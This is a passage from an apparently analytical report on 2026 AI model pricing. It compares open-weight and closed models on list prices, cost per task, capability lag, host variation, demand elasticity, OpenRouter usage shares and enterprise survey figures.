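K3's list prices were 70 per cent lower than Fable 5's and 40 to 50 per cent lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its actual run cost 57 per cent less than Fable 5's and 29 per cent less than Sol's. K3 lost part of its advantage because it produced about 130 million output tokens, against a median of about 63 million for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens cost $1,950, or 80 per cent of the bill. With the median number of output tokens and the same input, the run would have cost about $1,430, 58 per cent less than Sol's.

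K3 was also the slowest model in Taboga's comparison, at 33 output tokens a second, compared with 73 for Fable 5 and 177 for GLM-5.2. At those speeds, a 10,000-token answer takes about five minutes with K3 and less than one with GLM-5.2.

Willison describes an Artificial Analysis chart on which the 31 July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open model, scored 50 at about $0.028 a task. Models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, and those with higher scores cost between $0.40 and $3. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put the cost of Fable 5, which scored 60, at $3.25 a task.

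V4 Flash's lead seems to have been short. Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised its list prices on 16 August, increasing output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) as the labs whose models gave the highest score for their cost per task. OpenAI held most of the positions, and DeepSeek held none. The price rise may explain DeepSeek's absence, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

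Two models with identical list prices can also cost very different amounts to use. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). Both charge $8 and $40, so Fable 5.2 would have needed around twenty times as many tokens. OpenAI chose which test to publicise, and the gap is probably smaller on most work. But Artificial Analysis found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra used tokens more efficiently than almost every other model near the frontier.

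For agents, the price of cached input can matter more than the price of uncached input or output. Fable 5.2 charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra $0.40 and GPT-6 Astra $1. The median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If the whole prompt were cached and short-prompt prices applied, the input would cost about $0.028 with Fable 5.2, $0.057 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.142 with GPT-6 Astra.

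| Model | Headline price | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 16.4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 7.5 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 4.6 cents |

OpenAI's 20 per cent price cut reduced the cost of this request by 55 per cent, and Fable 5.2 cost 38 per cent less than its rival with the same list price. A model can still lose this advantage if it takes more steps to finish the task.

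### The cost of failures

The cost of a run also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. PitchBook (2026) considers a task that takes 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. At $10 and $50 per million tokens, the price of both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, an attempt costs $1.20. The tokens for each finished task cost $1.33 on average if 90 per cent of attempts succeed, and $1.85 if 65 per cent do. PitchBook then adds $17 for a failure, presumably for the time someone spends dealing with it.

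With a success rate of p and an attempt that costs a dollars, the average cost of a finished task is then

(a + 17 × (1 − p)) ÷ p

An attempt with K3 costs 36 cents if it uses the same number of tokens as Fable 5. If Fable 5 succeeds 90 per cent of the time and each failed attempt adds $17, its finished task costs $3.22. K3 matches that only if it succeeds about 86 per cent of the time. Without the $17, K3 would need to succeed 27 per cent of the time.

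A reliability advantage of about four percentage points on this task would therefore offset the whole difference in price between K3 and Fable 5. PitchBook's $17 cost per failure is an assumption that suits work a person has to check. When software can check the work automatically, as in converting files to a fixed format, a failure may cost almost nothing beyond the tokens, and the cheaper model is clearly the better choice. The cost of a failure is one way to put a figure on the quality term in the price cap.

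### How far behind open-weight models are

A price comparison is also unequal because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It measured the lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better.

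The definition of "clearly better" is generous to open models. Epoch AI refits its index many times on resampled scores and treats an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the refits. If an open model needs a higher central estimate to count as level, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Their developers may tune them on public tests.

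Mozilla reached a similar figure from different data. METR, a research organisation, estimates the longest task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In Mozilla's fit, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Open models therefore lag by log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, but this is a simplified calculation based on few models.

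Later measurements range from three to seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July | UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
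| December | Raschka | General capability | 93 days |

The July figure comes from Clark (2026). *Import AI 465* reports that the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The two cybersecurity estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened between July and October. Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is newer than the models in the other rows. Each strong new open model shortens the lag.

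Comparing models of equal quality measures the discount more fairly. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science and was priced 96 per cent below o1-preview. In July 2026, K3 roughly matched Opus 4.8 and cost 40 per cent less per token and 35 per cent less on the full run.

By late September even that discount was in doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher than K3 in July, and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, did better still on benchmarks, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10, a third less than Moonshot's July price for K3. An open-weight model that arrives four months late competes mostly with closed labs' mid-priced models, which became much cheaper during the year.

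### One model, many hosts

The price of an open-weight model is hard to determine because many companies host it and sell access. Li and colleagues measured hosts' services in the last quarter of 2025 using AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to them. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1.

For popular models, most hosts charged within 5 per cent of the developer's own price, but their services differed in several ways.

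- **Speed.** The same model responded much faster at some hosts than at others, and the developer's own service was not always the quickest. Many hosts became faster in the weeks after they added a model.
- **Slow responses.** At some hosts that handled over a million requests, fewer than 0.3 per cent were too slow by AI Ping's standard. At others, nearly 5 per cent were.
- **Length.** Some hosts accept less text than the model can handle. A host with a low limit is useless for reviewing a large codebase, whatever it charges.
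- **Errors.** Some hosts returned an empty reply, or an error message, marked as a success. The customer's software then has to work out for itself that the request failed.
- **Format.** Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts. On average, about 12 of them supported OpenAI's request format for a given model, and fewer than 4 supported Anthropic's.

The difference in formats affects the price cap. A company that wrote its software for Claude can move to far fewer hosts without changing that software, so it has a higher switching cost than an OpenAI customer.

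Similar list prices could mean that hosts have undercut one another until price reached serving cost, but they could equally mean that hosts have copied the developer's price. Hosts with different speeds and reliability presumably have different costs, so competition alone would probably produce more varied prices. Prices did vary for at least one model. Li and colleagues calculated that sending about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests to cheaper hosts would have cut the cost from 7,355 yuan at the official price to 4,577 yuan, a saving of 38 per cent. But about 77 per cent of AI Ping users' default routing settings favoured speed or throughput rather than price.

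Some models therefore have one list price across hosts, but the service buyers receive still varies. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, which benefits if hosts differ a lot. Nearly nine in ten requests came from within China, so hosts elsewhere may behave differently. The study also did not check that hosts ran identical weights, and a host that stores the weights at lower precision may be selling a slightly worse model under the same name.

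### Closed labs' price cuts in 2026

Closed labs cut prices repeatedly in the second half of the year. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, which it said was less than half the price of the earlier Mythos Preview. The table lists later cuts, some of which came with a new model version.

| Date | Model | Old price | New price | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 20% |
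| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 80% |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 50% input, 58% output |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | 50% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | 20% |
| 17 November | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | 20% |

The cuts were much deeper for small models. Luna's price fell by at least 90 per cent in under three months, while the leading models' prices fell by 20 per cent. A price cap would produce this pattern because it is tightest on routine work. The timing also fits, since OpenAI made the July cuts two weeks after Moonshot released K3. Axios noted in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) that labs usually wait months after a launch to cut prices, but OpenAI had waited three weeks. Axios also wrote that cheaper Chinese models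 had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

But OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency, and its July cuts left out Sol, the model closest to K3 in quality. It lowered Sol's price later in the summer, from $5 and $30 to a promotional $4 and $20. Luna also competes with small closed models, including Google's Gemini Flash. The price lists are therefore consistent with pressure from open-weight models, but also with ordinary competition between closed labs.

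At the top of the market, competition between closed labs is the likelier explanation for the price cuts. OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 and $50 until November, when Anthropic moved to $8 and $40. OpenAI matched those prices within weeks. K3 had been far cheaper than either since July, so a response to it could have come earlier. In November, three weeks after the release of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher and cost about 17 per cent less per task.

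Meanwhile, the price of OpenAI's most capable general model rose from $5 and $30 in July, when it was GPT-5.6 Sol, to $10 and $50 in September, when it was GPT-6 Astra. Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar results on the Intelligence Index, but not few enough to offset the higher price, according to Artificial Analysis' findings in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The increase is consistent with the theory that a lab charges more for its best model once open-weight rivals have taken its routine work, but it is equally consistent with the new model costing more to run.

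### How fast the price of a given capability falls

Buyers can often get the same quality later from a smaller model, so studies track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of capability, rather than the price of one particular model. Mozilla, drawing on data from Epoch AI and others, found that the price of GPT-4-level output fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year.

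Other estimates show a much faster fall. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Artificial Analysis put it at 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months. Even the slowest combination, tenfold in 18 months, is more than fourfold a year. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Luna matched frontier models from a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a seventeenfold fall.

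The choice of starting point probably explains much of the difference. A capability is most expensive when only one or two labs can supply it, and its price drops quickly once smaller models catch up. GPT-4-level quality has been common for years, so most of the drop in its price came early and the decline has since slowed. OpenAI also chose the comparison behind its own figure.

Bills may not fall even when the price of a fixed capability does. The talk also lists factors that raise the cost of a task: larger models, more reasoning tokens, and agents that may take 20 to 100 turns to finish a job.

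### Why prices fall

Four causes could lie behind a lower price, and outsiders can observe them to very different degrees.

Outsiders can see part of the fall in serving costs for open-weight models, but little of it for closed ones. In July, OpenAI cut Luna's price to $0.20 per million input tokens, from $1 at launch. If the new price still covers OpenAI's costs, and those costs fell only by the roughly 30 per cent that its published efficiency gains imply, then serving those tokens cost at most $0.29 before, and the gross margin at the launch price was at least 71 per cent. If unpublished savings were large, the old margin could have been lower. Serving also becomes cheaper when a smaller model reaches the same quality, but outsiders cannot measure that saving for models whose size is secret.

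**Thinner margins** are very hard to detect for any single model. The margin has to be calculated by subtracting estimated cost from price, as in the Luna calculation, so any error in the cost estimate carries over to it.

Buyers can tell that a price is promotional only if the seller labels it or later raises it. In its September price list, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's price as promotional and available until at least 21 November. The size of the next cut therefore depends on which earlier price is used for comparison. GPT-6 Sol costs 50 per cent less than GPT-5.6 Sol did under the promotion, but 60 per cent less for input and 67 per cent less for output than GPT-5.6 Sol did at launch.

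Taboga describes Chinese public subsidies in the form of state-guided investment funds, publicly funded computing centres, and vouchers that lower eligible firms' costs for computing, data and model services. Taboga concludes that the available information can't separate the effect of this support on prices from the effects of engineering efficiency and commercial strategy, and warns against treating any particular model's low price as simply the result of subsidy.

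Prices from hosts outside China offer a rough check for subsidies, because those hosts don't receive Chinese support. The American host Crusoe charged about two and a half times DeepSeek's price for R1. A subsidy could explain the gap, but DeepSeek's price is possible without one. At the speeds DeepSeek disclosed, its output would have cost only about 30 cents per million tokens to produce, even at an ordinary market rent for chips.

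DeepSeek's price increase in August is harder to interpret. Anyone can host its models, so an increase this large should have sent customers to cheaper hosts unless those hosts also had high costs or too few chips. DeepSeek's earlier prices may have been lower than other hosts could match, because of greater efficiency, a promotion or public support. Or chips may have become scarce enough for DeepSeek to charge more without losing customers it had room to serve. Either way, the limit that open-weight models put on a closed lab's prices can rise as well as fall.

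## Usage records: which models buyers choose

Whether an open-weight model limits a closed lab's price depends partly on how many buyers would switch to it. Usage records can show this, unlike price lists, but most are private. Closed labs keep theirs confidential, each host sees only its own customers, and nobody counts the tokens that companies generate on their own machines. Most public research therefore relies on data from the marketplace OpenRouter.

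### What OpenRouter records

OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account and one API. To switch from Claude to Kimi, a developer changes the model's name in the request. Customers pay the price set by the lab or host, and in late 2025 OpenRouter charged a 5.5 per cent fee on the credits they bought. It also publishes how many tokens each model processes, so outsiders can compare the use of closed and open-weight models.

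Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter accounts for between 0.3 and 1.06 per cent of the inference market, depending on the measure. Microsoft's Azure cloud processed about as many tokens in the second quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in the whole year. But OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*.

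OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most are developers of apps and agents, and about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies is programming. The records leave out chatbot subscriptions, contracts that large companies negotiate with a lab, and models that companies run themselves. People who choose a service that makes switching easy are probably more willing than most to leave a closed lab, so the data should exaggerate the appeal of open-weight models. Leaving out self-hosted models has the opposite effect. Nagle and Yue think the first bias is larger, but nobody has measured either.

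Token counts also include free use. xAI, for example, gave away its coding model for part of 2025, which raised its share of tokens without bringing in revenue. Some of the researchers also have a stake in the results. OpenRouter earns more when customers use many models, and its investor Andreessen Horowitz co-wrote one of the main studies. Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

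### Summer 2025: most of the tokens and nearly all the revenue

From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and about 96 per cent of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, while those of DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models, brought in $76,000.

Nagle and Yue put the average price that summer at $1.86 per million input tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. They give the ratio as six in their abstract, and Taboga repeats that figure alongside the two prices. The shares of tokens and revenue do imply that closed models earned about six times as much revenue per token as open ones. The two ratios may differ partly because the prices exclude output tokens.

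In July 2025, buyers used open models 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with the same price and benchmark results. This gap may be due more to who develops the models than to whether their weights are open. Zhang and colleagues, using data up to May 2026, compared models from the same developer and found no clear penalty for open weights.

### The estimate of $25 billion in unrealised savings

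Nagle and Yue calculated what buyers could have saved by switching:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and a benchmark score.
2. They moved all of each beaten model's tokens to the open model and worked out the new bill.
3. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among several suitable open models. Spending on OpenRouter fell by 57 to 80 per cent, with a median of 70.6 per cent.
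4. They applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025, which gives $24.8 billion.

The market estimate extrapolates from a survey by Menlo Ventures, another OpenRouter investor, of spending in the first half of the year. Two other estimates of the market's size raise the possible savings to as much as $48.3 billion.

The calculation assumes that benchmark scores measure everything buyers value. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million input tokens against $2.00, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. Its buyers either thought it was worth at least $1.82 more per million input tokens, faced switching costs of that size, or didn't know about Qwen. Nagle and Yue can't tell these explanations apart. The possible reasons they list include legal liability and a mistaken belief that using a Chinese model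 always means sending data to a Chinese company. The distinction matters for closed labs because ignorance should fade, while a real difference in quality supports a higher price for as long as it lasts.

The calculation also assumes that hosts could have served several times their usual traffic without raising prices, and that closed labs would have kept their prices the same while most of their customers left. Neither seems likely. The calculation also treats OpenRouter's customers as typical of the whole market.

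Part of the saving does not depend on open weights, since some buyers could have saved by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Nagle and Yue also calculated that users of open models would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year across the whole market if those models had not existed. By that measure, open models saved their users very little in 2025, partly because closed labs already sold cheap small models. The calculation holds closed prices fixed, so it leaves out any saving from closed labs charging less because open models exist.

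### Why a comparison across models gives almost no price response

*State of AI*, the December 2025 study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens. It compares each model's total use with the average price customers paid after discounts for cached input. A 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use.

If price cuts had that effect, a 30 per cent cut would raise a lab's usage by about 2 per cent and reduce its revenue by 28 to 29 per cent. Closed labs would then have no reason to cut prices, and cheap open models would hardly threaten them.

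But comparing different models hides most of the effect of price, because better models generally cost more and are used more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, and had about 9,000 times as much use. *State of AI* does not claim to have isolated the effect of price, and it predicts that buyers will become more sensitive to price as models become more alike.

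### Comparing like with like

Many hosts sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so comparing those hosts holds the model's quality fixed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 32,539 daily records from OpenRouter, each giving one host's price for one open-weight model and the tokens customers bought from it that day. Across all models and hosts on the same day, the price elasticity of demand was 0.55, meaning that a 1% lower price went with about 0.55% more tokens bought. Among hosts of the same model, after allowing for each host's usual level of use, it was 1.11.

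The 1.11 figure has problems too. OpenRouter's software chooses the host unless the customer does, and it favours cheap hosts by default, so some of the response to price comes from the software and not from buyers. The figure also reflects customers moving between hosts. A host that cuts its price mostly takes tokens from other hosts, while a cut by every host would attract only the extra use that lower prices create. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the response of total use is much smaller than 1.11 in the short run, though they think it may be larger over several years as companies find new uses.

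An elasticity of 1.11 is low for hosts selling the same model. A host that cuts its price by 10 per cent sells about 12 per cent more tokens, so its revenue rises by only 1 per cent while its costs rise by much more. Hosts therefore have little reason to undercut each other, which helps to explain why prices for the same model vary so widely on OpenRouter, sometimes with a standard deviation larger than the average price. Competition between hosts therefore seems weaker than in the theory of falling prices.

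Zhang and colleagues estimated how buyers choose between models, including closed ones. They compared models of equal measured capability from the same developer in the same week and found a price elasticity of about 0.7. They accept that this is probably too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. They also tried to use the release of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in January 2025 as an event that changed prices for reasons unrelated to quality, but posted prices barely moved, and the same method gave much the same answer for any other eight weeks. Following individual models through changes in their own prices gave an elasticity of 0.36, but labs rarely change the price of an existing model, and the margin of error includes zero.

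The last column gives the change in revenue that each elasticity would imply for a seller that cuts its price by 30 per cent.

| Source | What it compares | Elasticity | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models, with no allowance for quality | 0.05 to 0.07 | −28 to −29% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One model before and after a price change | 0.36 | −20% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Open-weight models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 | −15% |
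| Zhang and colleagues | Models of equal measured capability | 0.7 | −10% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.11 | +4% |

The estimates below one are hard to reconcile with how companies set prices. If elasticity were 0.7, a lab could raise its price by 10 per cent, lose about 6 per cent of its use and earn more revenue while serving fewer tokens. A lab that maximised profit would keep raising its price until elasticity exceeded one. Under the standard pricing rule, which Zhang and colleagues also use, gross margin equals one divided by elasticity, so a lab with a 70 per cent margin faces an elasticity of about 1.4. This is only a rough check, because labs may charge less to win customers, but it suggests that the elasticity a single lab faces is above one.

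Capability matters much more to these buyers than price. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. The models people used for programming improved by about one standard deviation in a year, so a four-month lead is worth about a third of a standard deviation. By those estimates, a closed lab with that lead could charge nearly four times an open rival's price and still match its share of use, all else equal. If buyers were twice as sensitive to price as estimated, the lab could charge about twice the rival's price. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 cost 3.3 times as much per token as Kimi K3, which is within that range.

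### How models lose their buyers

Use of frontier models on OpenRouter falls quickly. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 of them, defined as models in the top tenth for capability at release. The typical one lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of the end of its launch period, and about 96 per cent within a year, while its price hardly changed. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third. The other companies' models include both closed and open-weight ones, so these figures do not measure the effect of open weights alone.

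How fast a frontier model loses its share of tokens depends on the kind of work. In programming, the share halved every nine weeks. In role-play, where people use a model to act out stories and characters, halving took 29 weeks, and in translation the share did not fall. Programmers most strongly prefer capable models, so they leave old ones soonest. A lab that sells mainly to programmers needs to release better models often, whatever it charges.

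Demirer and colleagues studied several new model releases, which resemble natural experiments. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models barely changed. Google released its cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash the same month. It drew little use away from rival models, and total use rose by roughly as much as use of the new model. These comparisons cover only about three weeks after each release, too short a period to show the slower loss to competitors that Zhang and colleagues found over a year.

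Rival models also come out too often for a clean comparison between periods with and without a release. A model's share fell by about 23 per cent in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, and by about 21 per cent in the few four-week periods with no such release. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured where the lost share went instead of relying on release dates.

*State of AI* found that about 40 per cent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. It suggests that people stay with the first model that solves a problem they could not solve before. Unusually, some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, possibly after trying the alternatives.

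Companies on a large cloud appear to change models less than OpenRouter's customers do. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, studied records of individual firms on Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of these firms sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to one model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing work between them. Azure offered few closed models besides OpenAI's, and the records do not show whether a firm also bought from another cloud. Even with these limits, the records are a good reason not to assume that large companies change models as quickly as OpenRouter's customers.

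### The fall from 64 to 23 per cent

The picture from summer 2025 did not last. Taboga estimated the weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter.

| Week beginning | Total tokens (trillions) | Four US labs' closed models (trillions) | All other models (trillions) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
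| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs' share hardly moved in 2025, then fell sharply in six months. Their volume almost tripled in those six months, but everyone else's grew nearly sixteenfold. The four labs' volume rose 39-fold over the whole period, so these records give no sign of an absolute fall in the use of closed models. The "other" column includes some closed models from smaller labs as well as open-weight ones, so the open-weight share in July was somewhat below 77 per cent.

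Mozilla adds that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them from China. On 3 August DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests, ending Google's 51-week lead. DeepSeek raised its prices two weeks later. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase on its V4 Flash model as the end of a promotional launch price, once enough customers had adopted the model. If so, part of the growth in open-weight use that summer came from DeepSeek's temporary prices.

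Changes in share can also reverse. Demirer and colleagues show open models rising from about 25 per cent of tokens in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then returning to 25 per cent by December as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. The share in any one month is also uncertain. *State of AI* puts open models at about a third of tokens in late 2025, and Nagle and Yue's average for that summer is 21 per cent. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30 per cent all year, which contradicts their chart. Differences in how the studies count free use and classify models probably explain some of this. The drop in 2026 is much too large for such differences to explain, but it rests on one marketplace and had lasted only six months by July.

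### Losing share and gaining revenue

A lab's share of tokens says little about its revenue until one knows what each token sells for. If closed models have a share s of tokens and sell each token for r times the price of the others, their share of revenue is

s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

With the 23 per cent share of July 2026, the result depends heavily on r.

| Closed price ÷ price of other models | Closed labs' share of revenue |
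|---|---|
| 2 | 37% |
| 3.3 | 50% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 70% |

At the price ratios of summer 2025, the four labs would still have taken about two thirds of the revenue with less than a quarter of the tokens. The price ratio in July 2026 is uncertain, since Fable 5 cost 3.3 times as much as Kimi K3 but GPT-5.2 cost about ten times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Any free use of the other models would raise the closed labs' share of revenue further.

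Tokens from closed models sell for more partly because buyers use them for different work. In 2025 more than half of the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter were for role-play, while Anthropic took over 60 per cent of spending on programming for most of the year. In late 2025 customers also paid different prices for different uses, averaging $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine marketing and $0.17 for translation. An open model can therefore process many tokens for low-priced uses without taking much revenue from a closed lab.

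Revenue on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold over the first year of a typical frontier model, according to Zhang and colleagues. If closed labs' share of revenue fell from 96 to 50 per cent while the total grew twelvefold, their revenue would still rise more than sixfold. Buyers also moved to better models as prices fell. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 71 per cent a year, but the average price buyers paid fell by only 17 per cent.

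Those are list prices, however, and discounts for cached input may have lowered actual payments by more. The four labs' volume grew 2.9-fold between January and July 2026, so their revenue on OpenRouter rose unless the average payment per token fell by at least 65 per cent or so. Cached input is priced at about an eighth of uncached input, so a rise in the cached share of input from 30 to 85 per cent would cause such a fall, and a rapid move from chat to agents could raise the share that much. Closed labs almost certainly earned much more from OpenRouter in July 2026 than in January 2025, but the evidence that their revenue rose between January and July 2026 is weaker.

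OpenRouter's growth also makes the labs look stronger than they are, because its paid revenue has grown faster than the largest developers' own revenue. A typical frontier model on OpenRouter earned only about 8 per cent less a year after launch, because the marketplace had grown so much. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the model would have earned 67 to 78 per cent less. A closed lab can therefore lose share of tokens and still grow, but mostly by replacing its models before their revenue disappears.

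## Surveys and company reports of switching

OpenRouter's records are a poor guide to which models a bank or a manufacturer uses. Surveys, payment records and companies' own reports cover ordinary buyers better. Their estimates of open-weight use range from 4 to 79 per cent, mainly because they count different things.

### Dollars, tokens and firms

The most detailed recent survey is *2026* (2026), the annual report on corporate AI from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that holds shares in Anthropic, a closed lab. Menlo paid the polling company Morning Consult to question about 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September 2026. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports that open-weight models' share of US companies' tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent in the year to September, while their share of spending on models fell from 6 to 4 per cent.

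Prices explain the difference, since open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that use of open models grew 22.5-fold over the year while their average price fell by a factor of 3.3, which implies that spending on them rose to nearly seven times its earlier level.

Other sources use different measures, and several of their publishers also have an interest in the answer:

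- Databricks, a data company that sells access to models, counts its corporate customers' tokens, as Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports.
- Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, uses its customers' payments. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) counts firms that pay for platforms offering many models, as a rough stand-in for open-weight use.
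- The research firm IDC asked large US companies whether they used any model made in China. ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) relays the result.
- Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, surveyed software developers with the research firm SlashData.
- The consultancy Capgemini, which advises companies on AI, asked executives what they expected, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026).

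| Source and date | Who it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | About 400 US decision-makers | 4% of spending, 19% of tokens |
| Databricks, November 2026 | Its corporate customers | 30.9% of tokens, up from 7.3% in July |
| Ramp, August 2026 | US businesses that use Ramp | 6.4% of firms that spend on AI pay such a platform |
| IDC, by July 2026 | 260 decision-makers at US firms with over 1,000 staff | 47% use a Chinese model for at least one purpose |
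| Mozilla, 2026 | Software developers worldwide | 79% use open models, 71% closed ones |
| Capgemini, September 2026 | 259 executives at firms with revenue above $1 billion | 58% expect to use open-weight models more |

Suppose a company uses Qwen to answer customers' emails, which account for a tenth of its tokens, and Claude for everything else. IDC would count it as a user of Chinese models. At Menlo's average prices, Qwen would account for 2 per cent of the company's bill. Ramp would miss the company if it ran Qwen on its own servers, but would count a firm that used a multi-model platform only for closed models.

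The figures from Menlo and Databricks may be consistent, since Menlo's 19 per cent in September falls between Databricks' figures for July and November. But a fourfold rise in four months on one company's platform could come from a few large customers.

Menlo's 4 per cent may be too low. Menlo Ventures (2025) left the revenue of model-serving companies such as Fireworks out of its market estimate, but many users of open weights pay these hosts. If the 2026 estimate follows the same rule, it misses some of this spending. Companies that run models themselves pay for chips and engineers, which also may not appear in a survey of model spending.

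Buyers also do not always know what kind of models they use. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed 102 people in September who worked for, or consulted to, organisations with at least 100 employees. Of those who answered the question about open weights, 27 per cent could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Most of the organisations running open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese lab. Surveys like IDC's therefore measure buyers' awareness of open-weight models as well as their use of them.

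### Two investors, two leaders

Menlo estimates that Anthropic took 55 per cent of companies' API spending in 2026, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI rose from 27 to 31 per cent and Google fell from 21 to 9. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, instead found OpenAI in the lead, with about 56 per cent of spending, in a survey of 100 executives at very large companies published in January (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*).

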